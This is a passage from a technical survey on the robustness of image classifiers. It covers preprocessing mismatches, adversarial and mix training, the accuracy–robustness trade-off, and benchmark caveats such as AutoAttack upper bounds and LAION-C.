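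The column for decoding probably includes some of the effect of resizing. Four MobileNetV2s in ImageNet-S have the same clean accuracies as those in *SysNoise*, so they are almost certainly the same networks. The full-width one gets 73.12% with DALI. With Pillow's decoder and Pillow's bilinear resizing, it loses 1.38 points, which matches the decoding loss in *SysNoise*. If Pillow still does the decoding but OpenCV does the resizing, the loss is only 0.73 points, so changing the resizing alone removes almost half of the "decoding" loss. This would also explain why ResNet-50 loses only another 0.71 points when *SysNoise* adds the worst resizing method on top of a different decoder, although that method on its own lowers its accuracy by 1.69 points.

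Low precision, by contrast, does more harm when combined with other mismatches. INT8 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 points on top of the other mismatches. A network that does well in an INT8 test on correctly prepared pictures may therefore do worse on a real device. Xiao and colleagues studied this with ResNets, RegNetX and MobileNetV2, using three methods that train the network to work at low precision. The fewer bits a network used, the more vulnerable it was to different decoders and resizing methods. Nearest-neighbour resizing did the most damage, while bilinear, bicubic and area-averaging did the least.

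Preprocessing can matter far more in other applications. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) measures fetal heads in images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Squeezing the images to the network's input size gave an average error of 49 mm. Adding borders to preserve their shape (letterboxing) reduced the error to 17 mm with the same trained networks. For detectors of AI-generated images, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that resizing images to 512 pixels instead of keeping their native size raised one detector's AUROC on images from the generator BigGAN from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.91. It also changed the ranking of generators by how easy they are to detect. Neither task is ImageNet classification, and both involve larger changes to image shape or size than ImageNet-S does.

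### Conflicting results on adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training makes a ResNet-50 more robust to resizing, but *SysNoise* reports that it does harm, especially for decoding and resizing. The table lists some of the ResNet-50s from the ImageNet-S experiment, with each model's lowest accuracy, mean and deviation across the six resizing methods.

| Training | DALI | Pillow bilinear | Lowest | Mean | Deviation |
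|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% | 2.27 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 | 75.0% | 75.2% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 1.63 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 | 74.1% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.13 |
| Strongest $\ell_2$ training | 56.4% | 54.3% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 0.36 |

The ordinary network is at least 16 points more accurate than the last network under each of the six resizing methods, so it is the better choice for unattacked pictures, even though the last network has by far the best NSD of the four. Very mild adversarial training does help slightly. At a budget of 0.05, it raises the lowest accuracy by 1.1 points and the mean by 0.4, but lowers accuracy with Pillow's bilinear method by 0.4.

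The choice of reference seems to explain the harm in *SysNoise*, which measures every loss relative to DALI, whereas Wang and colleagues exclude DALI when calculating their deviation. Moving from DALI to Pillow raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowers that of the most strongly adversarially trained network by 2.1. In the same experiment, the adversarially trained network therefore varies less across the six resizing methods but loses more accuracy relative to DALI. This explanation is an inference because *SysNoise* tested other adversarially trained networks, but a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 follows the same pattern in ImageNet-S and loses 1.7 points.

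RobustART is harder to reconcile, because Tang and colleagues also use the standard deviation, yet they found that adversarial training made CNNs less stable. The result may depend on how stable the network was before adversarial training. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the table has a deviation of 2.27, while the ResNet-50 used to illustrate the NSD has a deviation of only 0.55. Wang and colleagues state that they prepared the training images for all the networks in their architecture comparison with Pillow. However, the ResNet-50 from that comparison is most accurate with DALI, and its match with the MobileNetV2s in *SysNoise* also suggests that it was trained with DALI. If RobustART's ResNet-50 began with a similarly small deviation, adversarial training had little room to reduce it.

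In RobustART, low accuracy alone does not explain the improvement for transformers and Mixers. Under the half scheme, which trains on clean and attacked pictures together, NSD improved from −0.652 to −0.385 for ViT-B/16 and from −0.618 to −0.407 for Mixer-B/16, while clean accuracy rose. With the recipe tuned for transformers, the ViT's NSD improved much less, from −0.409 to −0.378.

### Augmentation and adaptation at test time

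Augmentation that helps against blur or snow does not reliably help against system noise. *SysNoise* compares a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained using AugMix and two other methods, alone or in combination. Augmentation reduced the losses from decoding and ceiling mode but increased those from resizing and low precision, and no method helped with all five mismatches tested. This fits RobustART's finding that AugMix lowers the NSD, though Mixup raised it in that study.

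Another idea is to let the network adjust itself after deployment. TENT, a method for doing this, updates some of the network's weights on unlabelled test pictures to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

which is low when the network is confident. TENT made nearly everything worse. ResNet-50's loss from decoding rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points, and Swin-T's rose from 0.18 to 7.32. *SysNoise* suggests that the differences between systems are too small for adaptation to be useful. The updates themselves may do most of the damage, since ResNet-50 loses 3.78 points with TENT under colour conversion, which costs it only 0.09 without. Running TENT on correctly prepared pictures would show this directly, but the published comparison uses the accuracy without TENT as its baseline throughout.

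### Mix training

The most direct remedy is to show the network several kinds of preprocessing. In mix training, which Wang and colleagues proposed, the software picks a decoder or resizing method at random during training instead of always using the same one. The network and its loss stay the same. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each of the six resizing methods and once with a random mixture, then tested each version on all six. These are four of the results, in percent:

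| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | Mean of six | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 74.5 | 2.02 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 0.46 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.63 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 0.27 |

Mix training cuts the deviation to 0.27 without the drop in accuracy that strong adversarial training causes. Compared with a network trained only on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method, a mix-trained network is 0.4 points less accurate on test images resized the same way, but 3.7 points more accurate on those resized with a nearest-neighbour method. Here a smaller deviation does mean a better network, because the lowest accuracy also rises.

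A network trained on Pillow's bilinear images loses 4.4 points on Pillow's nearest-neighbour images, but one trained the other way round loses only 1.1. When Pillow's bilinear method shrinks an image, it averages over a wider area, which removes jagged edges. Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves them in, and so to some extent does OpenCV's bilinear method, which always uses four pixels. A network trained without jagged edges probably treats them as real detail, whereas one that has learned to ignore them also handles smooth images well. This makes OpenCV's bilinear method a good choice when only one method can be used in training, since a network trained with it has a mean accuracy within 0.2 points of one trained on the mixture.

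Training with a mix of decoders reduced the deviation to 0.07, compared with 0.36 to 0.66 for training with a single decoder, and accuracy stayed around 76.5%. It is less certain that mixing is needed. In this experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images, but in Wang and colleagues' other tests the two decoders gave almost identical accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and each result seems to come from a single training run.

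Wang and colleagues tested mix training only on the methods it had sampled, so its benefit on an unfamiliar library is unknown. Research on analog chips, whose calculations are slightly random, suggests the benefit may not fully carry over. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025), a small CNN trained with one level of hardware noise was most accurate at that level and got worse as the noise moved away from it. Random noise in a circuit differs from a fixed rounding rule, but researchers could easily run a similar check on preprocessing by training on five of the six resizing methods and testing on the sixth.

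## Trade-offs between clean accuracy and kinds of robustness

Mix training makes a network more stable across resizing methods and lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point. Adversarial training lowers it much more. The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is separate from trade-offs between kinds of robustness. A technique could reduce clean accuracy yet help against every kind of noise, or leave clean accuracy unchanged while making a network more robust to blur and less robust to adversarial attacks.

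### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training usually give the clean and robust accuracy of the new network, but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply this missing reference. For a robust network $m$ with clean accuracy $a_m$ and a reference accuracy $r$, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m,r) = a_m - r$$

The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, and the gap depends heavily on the choice of $r$. All gaps below are in percentage points.

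| Reference | Reference accuracy | Mean gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 91.0% | −17.9 | −38.1 to −9.5 |
| Best by the robust network's publication year | 91.0% (median) | −17.8 | −37.3 to −9.5 |
| Median ordinary network | 82.6% | −9.5 | −29.7 to −1.1 |
| Same or closest architecture | 83.1% (median) | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |

The last row comes closest to measuring what adversarial training does to a given design. The first row compares a robust network with the most accurate classifier available, so it also includes the effects of architecture and training data. The best ordinary network is CoCa (2022), which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Bunzel also calculates the references without networks that used extra data, but the best accuracy stays at 91.0%, so this filter seems not to have removed CoCa. The median is also an imprecise reference,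 because the 105 ordinary networks on the leaderboard include some that were trained on only a few examples per class.

Even the architecture-matched gap is approximate. Bunzel compares modified designs, such as a ViT with a convolutional stem, to the nearest standard version, and takes many reference accuracies from networks trained with their original recipes. Newer recipes would raise those accuracies and widen the gap. Differences in recipe may also explain why one robust network beats its reference by 0.4 points, although Bunzel calls the gap "universally negative".

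Liu and colleagues tested 11 architectures after both ordinary and adversarial training. In their results, clean accuracy averaged 6.8 points lower after adversarial training. The gap was smallest for the largest network in each family, falling from 9.8 points for ResNet-50 to 5.8 for ResNet-152, and from 7.1 for ConvNeXt-S to 6.2 for ConvNeXt-L. Most of the ordinary networks were published models, so the ordinary and adversarial training recipes do not match exactly here either.

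The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has also narrowed over time. Robust ImageNet networks from 2019 average 62.6% clean accuracy in VanillaBench, 25 points below the best ordinary network of that year. Those from 2024 average 77.4%, less than 14 points below that year's best ordinary network.

### Comparing networks and splitting the error

Su and colleagues proposed a trade-off in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), after finding that attacks needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate of 18 ordinary ImageNet networks. They summarised the relationship as

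$$\ell_\infty\text{ distance} = \big[4.3\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 8.5\big]\times 10^{-2}$$

This gives a distance of 0.046 at 60% accuracy and 0.016 at 80%, about a third as much. But the 18 networks differ in architecture and training, so something other than accuracy could be responsible for the drop. Among adversarially trained networks, the relationship is reversed. On a sample of 1,000 images, Liu and colleagues measured 67.0% clean and 34.1% robust accuracy for ResNet-50, against 79.7% and 62.3% for Swin-L. A better network can improve both clean and robust accuracy, so a real trade-off has to be one that exists when the architecture and training data are fixed.

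Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of images the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across a decision boundary within the budget. The average robust network in VanillaBench has a natural error of 26.9% and a boundary error of 26.4%, for a total of 53.3%. Ordinary versions of the same architectures have a natural error of about 18.4%, but an attack at 4/255 breaks nearly all their correct predictions, so their boundary error is close to 82%. Adversarial training thus adds 8.5 points of natural error and removes about 55 points of boundary error. Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, TRADES,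 that lets an engineer choose how much weight to give each kind of error.

### A case in which the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

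With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$ can move this average to about $-0.03y$, and its sign is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack barely moves the strong feature, for instance from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change and a classifier that uses only that sign keeps its 95% accuracy.

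The robust accuracy of any other classifier depends on what it does when the strong feature and the weak average disagree. On clean data, the weak average is almost always the one to trust. After the attack, the strong feature is right in 95% of cases and the weak average is almost always wrong. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. Suppose it sides with the strong feature in a share $s$ of all disagreements. If the weak average is treated as perfect on clean data, the clean error $\delta$ and the robust accuracy are

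$$\delta = (1-p)\,s, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = p\,s = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ can exceed this robust accuracy. With $p=0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$:

| Share of disagreements decided by the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 76% |
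| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Gaining the last four points of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in a slight variation of this task, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ on both measures.

### Limited data as an alternative explanation

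The trade-off in this task arises because the attack can make the evidence point to the wrong label. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that attacks on photographs are too small for people to notice, so people are both accurate and robust classifiers. With enough data, they argue, a network should be able to match this. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

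*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Suppose that images from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. After a change of at most $\varepsilon$, an image is still within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class still classifies it correctly. The paper finds that real image datasets are separated in this way and attributes the trade-off to current training methods. But picking the nearest class requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, and a network has to infer this from a limited sample.

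Raghunathan and colleagues show how a limited sample can cause a trade-off even when every training label is correct. In their example, training a linear model with three weights picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The true weights are 1, 0 and some third value. The only training example, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight, so training sets the other two to 0. If a second correctly labelled example is added, (1, 1, 0) with output 1, the smallest values that fit it are ½ for each of the first two weights. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away.

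Whether accuracy improves depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squared values of the first two features, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error changes from

$$\lambda_1 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda_2$$

With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough varied examples would determine all three weights and remove the problem.

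This analysis suggests a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these together with the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method removes the trade-off in linear regression without label noise. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, it only reduces it:

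| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with the extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points when both networks have them. Raghunathan and colleagues report that, at smaller budgets, robust self-training gave better clean accuracy than ordinary training on the labelled images.

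The two groups also disagree about how the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training changes with the amount of labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrank on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, mainly on MNIST, and reduced it when data were plentiful. Both patterns could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for weak attacks, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero, while for attacks strong enough to change the true label it never disappears.

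### A different definition of robustness

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues trace the trade-off to the usual definition of robust error. Let $p(\cdot|x)$ be the true class probabilities for image $x$, $p_\theta$ the network's probabilities, and $D$ a measure of the difference between them. The usual definition and their replacement, SCORE, are

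$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot|x),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot|x'),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within the budget around $x$. Suppose that a blurry picture has a 60% chance of showing a dog, and that a slightly altered version has a 40% chance. The usual definition penalises a network for predicting 40% on the altered picture, although that is the correct probability. A perfect classifier therefore has a positive robust error under the usual definition and none under SCORE.

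SCORE would also remove the trade-off in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, but in an unsatisfying way. The attack makes the features more typical of the wrong label, so SCORE would count that label as correct. This makes sense when a change alters the evidence. But a clear photograph of a dog still clearly shows a dog after a change of 4/255, so the two definitions should nearly agree on most ImageNet pictures. The definition probably matters most for ambiguous pictures and for classes that look alike.

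### What the ImageNet results can decide

The loss of clean accuracy that accompanies robustness has shrunk since 2019, which shows that much of the early loss was avoidable, but not whether the rest is. The robust networks may also have fallen short of the best their architectures could do. When Liu and colleagues added label smoothing, weight averaging and two kinds of augmentation to the adversarial training of a Swin-S, its clean accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.6% and its robust accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6%. Both could rise because the first network was below its limit, so the result doesn't rule out an unavoidable trade-off for networks that have reached theirs.

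Another possible explanation for the smaller losses of larger networks is that a smaller network may be too limited to represent a solution that is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this idea to Nakkiran (2019) but doubt that it applies to deep networks, which can fit even random labels perfectly. Fitting a training set is easier than being robust on new images, however, so the ImageNet results do not rule out this explanation.

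VanillaBench can't test the limited-data explanation, because 29 of its 30 ImageNet networks used no additional training data. When Liu and colleagues started the adversarial training of a Swin-B from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 0.1. Both gains are small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. Unlike AdvXL, however, that network was not trained on attacked versions of its extra images. A fairer test would compare AdvXL with an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same images, and repeat the comparison with smaller training sets. If limited data is the cause, the gap between the two networks should approach zero as the training set grows.

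### Robustness curves

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ARES-Bench, is better suited to comparing different kinds of robustness. It covers 55 ImageNet models, including ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins, after ordinary training, pre-training on ImageNet-21K, self-supervised learning or adversarial training. For attacks, it reports accuracy as a curve over the perturbation budget. A binary search finds the smallest budget $\varepsilon_i$ at which the attack makes the network misclassify image $i$, with $\varepsilon_i=0$ if the network is already wrong. The curve for $N$ images is then

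$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\varepsilon_i > \varepsilon)$$

Suppose the smallest attack budgets at which a classifier mislabels each of five images are 0, 0.3, 0.8, 3 and 6 brightness levels. Its accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 4.

Two networks' accuracy curves can cross as the attack budget grows, and a test at a single budget would then rank them misleadingly. Among networks trained without adversarial examples, Swin-B has higher clean accuracy than the ViT but loses accuracy faster as the budget grows. Curves can also cross after adversarial training. A ResNet-152 trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 46.7% at that budget, while one trained at 16/255 has 41.0% there but does better at 8/255. The second network also has lower clean accuracy, 67.0% against 72.4%. Robustness to large attacks may therefore reduce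 robustness to small ones, although different teams trained the two networks and their recipes may explain part of the difference.

### Does robustness to attacks reduce robustness to natural noise?

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within an architecture, but their results for individual datasets are more mixed. The table shows how scores changed when adversarial training replaced ordinary training for the same 11 architectures.

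| Test images | Main difference from ordinary photographs | Architectures that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | Altered texture | 11 of 11 | +4.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 10 of 11 | +7.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 8 of 11 | +3.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption such as noise, blur and fog | 1 of 11 | −9.5 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 finds hard | 1 of 11 | −12.3 |
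| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 0 of 11 | −7.7 |
| ImageNet-V | Viewpoints chosen to mislead a network | 0 of 11 | −6.6 |

Adversarial training helps when a picture keeps an object's shape but changes its texture or style, but it hurts when the object appears from an unfamiliar angle or in an unusual setting. Liu and colleagues point out that relying on shape doesn't help with such changes. They single out ViT-B as an exception because its average score rises, but it still gets worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V.

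That average overstates the conflict for some networks because three of its ten test sets contain ordinary photographs. After adversarial training, ResNet-50's average falls by 3.9 points across all ten sets, but by only 1.4 across the seven in the table.

Some of the losses may also be due to lower clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L (78.1%) has almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary ResNet-152 (78.2%). The ConvNeXt-L scores about two points lower on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, but 10 points higher on ImageNet-C and 19 points higher on ImageNet-R. The two networks differ in architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. But it does show that when two networks have nearly equal clean accuracy, the one that is much more robust to attacks can also handle most kinds of natural noise better.

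Other forms of training show no consistent trade-off either. In ARES-Bench, pre-training on ImageNet-21K improved natural robustness throughout, but it made ViT more robust to attacks and Swin less robust to them. MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, made ResNet-50 more robust to attacks and slightly improved its average performance on natural noise.

### How each technique affects accuracy and robustness

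The next table shows the direction of each technique's effects, as reported by Tang and colleagues. In their text, they describe the effect on clean accuracy only for adversarial training and for AdamW on lightweight CNNs. The other signs in the clean-accuracy column come from Yang, Shi and colleagues (augmentation on ResNet-50), ARES-Bench (pre-training), and Bai and colleagues (AdamW on ResNet-50). A plus means better, a minus worse, 0 little or no effect, "?" an unclear effect, and "n/r" not reported.

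| Technique | Networks | Clean accuracy | Adversarial noise | Natural noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CNNs | − | + | − on ImageNet-C, + on ImageNet-P | − |
| Adversarial training | ViT, Mixer | − | + | + | + |
| Half adversarial training | CNNs | − | n/r | n/r | n/r |
| Half adversarial training, aligned recipe | ViT, Mixer | + | + | + | + |
| Mixup | All | + (ResNet-50) | − | + | + |
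| AugMix | All | + (ResNet-50) | − | + | − |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training | CNNs, ViT | + | − | + | − |
| Weight averaging | CNNs | n/r | + | − | n/r |
| Weight averaging | ViT, Mixer | n/r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | All | n/r | + | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout | CNNs | n/r | − | ? | ? |
| Dropout | ViT, Mixer | n/r | − | + | + |
| AdamW in place of SGD | ResNet, RegNetX | − | − | − | − |
| AdamW in place of SGD | MobileNetV3, ShuffleNetV2 | + | + | + | + |

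Adversarial and natural robustness often conflict, but the conflict can be avoided. They move in opposite directions under Mixup, AugMix and pre-training, and also with weight averaging in CNNs and dropout in transformers. They move together when the optimiser changes, and when ViTs and Mixers are adversarially trained. Many of these patterns hold in most cases but not all, and some of the effects are small.

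Combining techniques can also change the signs in the table. Mixup has a minus sign there, but when Liu and colleagues added it to the adversarial training of Swin-S, robust accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.9% and clean accuracy from 74.5% to 76.4%. They attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, since Mixup's blended images make it harder for the network to memorise the attacks it sees in training.

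## What benchmark scores cannot establish

A training technique can make a network better on one robustness test and worse on another, and the ranking of architectures also changes from test to test. Tang and colleagues list these as the five best networks on several of RobustART's tests, all trained with the aligned recipe.

| Test | Five best networks, in order |
|---|---|
| Clean images | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152, Swin-B |
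| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16, ViTAE-T |
| All nine attacks | ViT-B/32, ViTAE-S, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16, Mixer-L/16 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101, RepVGG-B3 |
| ImageNet-A | Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, Swin-S, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 |
| ImageNet-O | ResNeXt-101, Swin-B, Swin-T, ViTAE-S, Swin-S |
| System noise | EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50, ResNeXt-101, ResNet-152 |

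Calling a network "the most robust" is meaningful only if the test is specified. ViTAE-S is the only network on the lists of those most resistant to attacks that also appears on another list. RepVGG-B3 ranks fifth on corrupted images, but only 4.1% of its correct predictions remain correct under the weakest version of the nine attacks.

### Reversals between attacks and between budgets

Rankings also reverse between adversarial attacks. ViT is more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM, and FGSM's single large step could explain why. Suppose the loss on some image rises over the first third of that step and then falls again. FGSM steps past the peak and the prediction stays correct, while an attack with smaller steps finds the peak and changes the prediction. The FGSM score then counts the image as correct even though the network misclassifies it under another perturbation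 within the same budget. AutoAttack searches more thoroughly, so its ranking deserves more weight.

Under PGD, DeiT leads ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but trails it at 2/255. ResNeXt's lead at 2/255 probably consists mostly of images on which PGD failed and another attack would have succeeded, because hardly any ordinarily trained network has correct predictions left at that budget once all nine attacks have run. Both rankings could still be right, since resisting a tiny change and resisting a larger one are different abilities.

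### What surviving an attack proves

One successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on that image. A failed attack proves only that the search failed. Let $R^*$ be the share of images that no permitted change can make the network misclassify, $R_A$ the share that survives a set of attacks $A$, and $R_B$ the share that survives a larger set $B$ containing $A$. If a certification method proves a share $C$ safe, then

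$$C \;\leq\; R^* \;\leq\; R_B \;\leq\; R_A$$

Adding attacks can lower a model's WCAR score but cannot raise it. WCAR is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, although Tang and colleagues call it a "lower bound".

Robustness scores can fall sharply as more attacks are added. At the smallest budgets, 36.6% of WRN-101-2's correct predictions survive PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but only 9.6% survive all nine attacks, so the other eight break about three-quarters of the predictions that survived PGD. For RepVGG-B3, the figures are 23.7% and 4.1%. Part of the drop occurs because some of the other attacks use different norms and can make changes that PGD's limit rules out. Even so, a tenth attack could lower the scores further.

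Croce and colleagues describe a case where even AutoAttack greatly overestimated a network's robustness. Xiao and others had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their CIFAR-10 defence, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack reduces robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. For most networks, different strong attacks give much closer results. On a well-known CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the results of the two best attacks differ by 0.03 points, which is good evidence, though not proof, that a stronger attack would lower the score only slightly.

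Ranking networks by these upper limits can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose one network scores 20% and another 18%, but their true robust accuracies are 10% and 15%. Both scores are valid upper limits, but the ranking is wrong. The ranking is reliable only if the scores overestimate each network's robust accuracy by about the same amount, and gradient masking, for example, can make the overestimate larger for some networks than for others.

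### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, they argue, it alters pictures so much that a simple detector would stop it in practice. Their detector measures how much of each spatial frequency a picture contains and passes the result to a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which has learned to separate attacked pictures from clean ones. They then count only the attacks that fool the classifier and also escape the detector:

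$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of attacks the detector misses}$$

The next table gives this rate in percent for an ordinarily trained WideResNet. The DeepFool and C&W attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network. All three attacks fooled the unprotected network on every image.

| Images | AutoAttack | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
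| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0.0 | 53.3 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11.0 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4.3 | 48.3 | 46.0 |

The measure leaves out false alarms, but these can be calculated from the published F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On ImageNet, this detector wrongly flags about 34% of clean pictures at 32 pixels and 39% at 64, which would make it useless in a product. A second version, which also examines the network's internal responses, missed at most one AutoAttack picture in 300 at either size and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean pictures, which supports the basic claim.

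It is less clear whether this counts against the benchmark. None of the attackers knew about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for changes that leave the frequencies looking normal, and Croce and colleagues point out that attacks adapted to a particular defence have broken many defences that first appeared strong. AutoAttack also uses its whole perturbation budget even when a much smaller change would fool the network, as it would with this WideResNet. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack less successful than the alternatives. But an adversarially trained network forces every attacker to make larger changes, so DeepFool and C&W might lose much of their advantage against the networks that RobustBench ranks.

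The two sides are partly answering different questions. RobustBench measures the classifier alone, using perturbation budgets chosen to keep the correct label the same, whether or not a detector could notice the change. Someone who plans to run a detector needs to test it together with the classifier, against attacks designed to fool both.

Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. As they enlarged the images from 32 to 128 pixels per side, AutoAttack became easier to detect, while DeepFool and C&W remained about as hard to detect as before. These results concern detection and provide little evidence about whether networks keep their ranking as images grow. Testing that would require training the same architectures at several image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide a separate reason for caution, since larger inputs made networks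 easier to attack under an $\ell_\infty$ limit in their experiments.

A perturbation budget is also a poor measure of what people see. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that blur, rotation and similar changes preserve the label even when their norm is large. For example, brightening a 224 × 224 picture by 10 levels out of 255 gives an $\ell_2$ change of about 15, nearly twice RobustART's largest budget, yet leaves every object recognisable. Robustness within a budget therefore covers only a small part of the changes a classifier should ignore.

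### Are the old corruptions still new?

Corrupted images test how a network handles the unfamiliar only if the corruptions really are unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that those in ImageNet-C no longer are for networks trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and compression damage. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance between collections, which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their image features:

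$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, their replacement.

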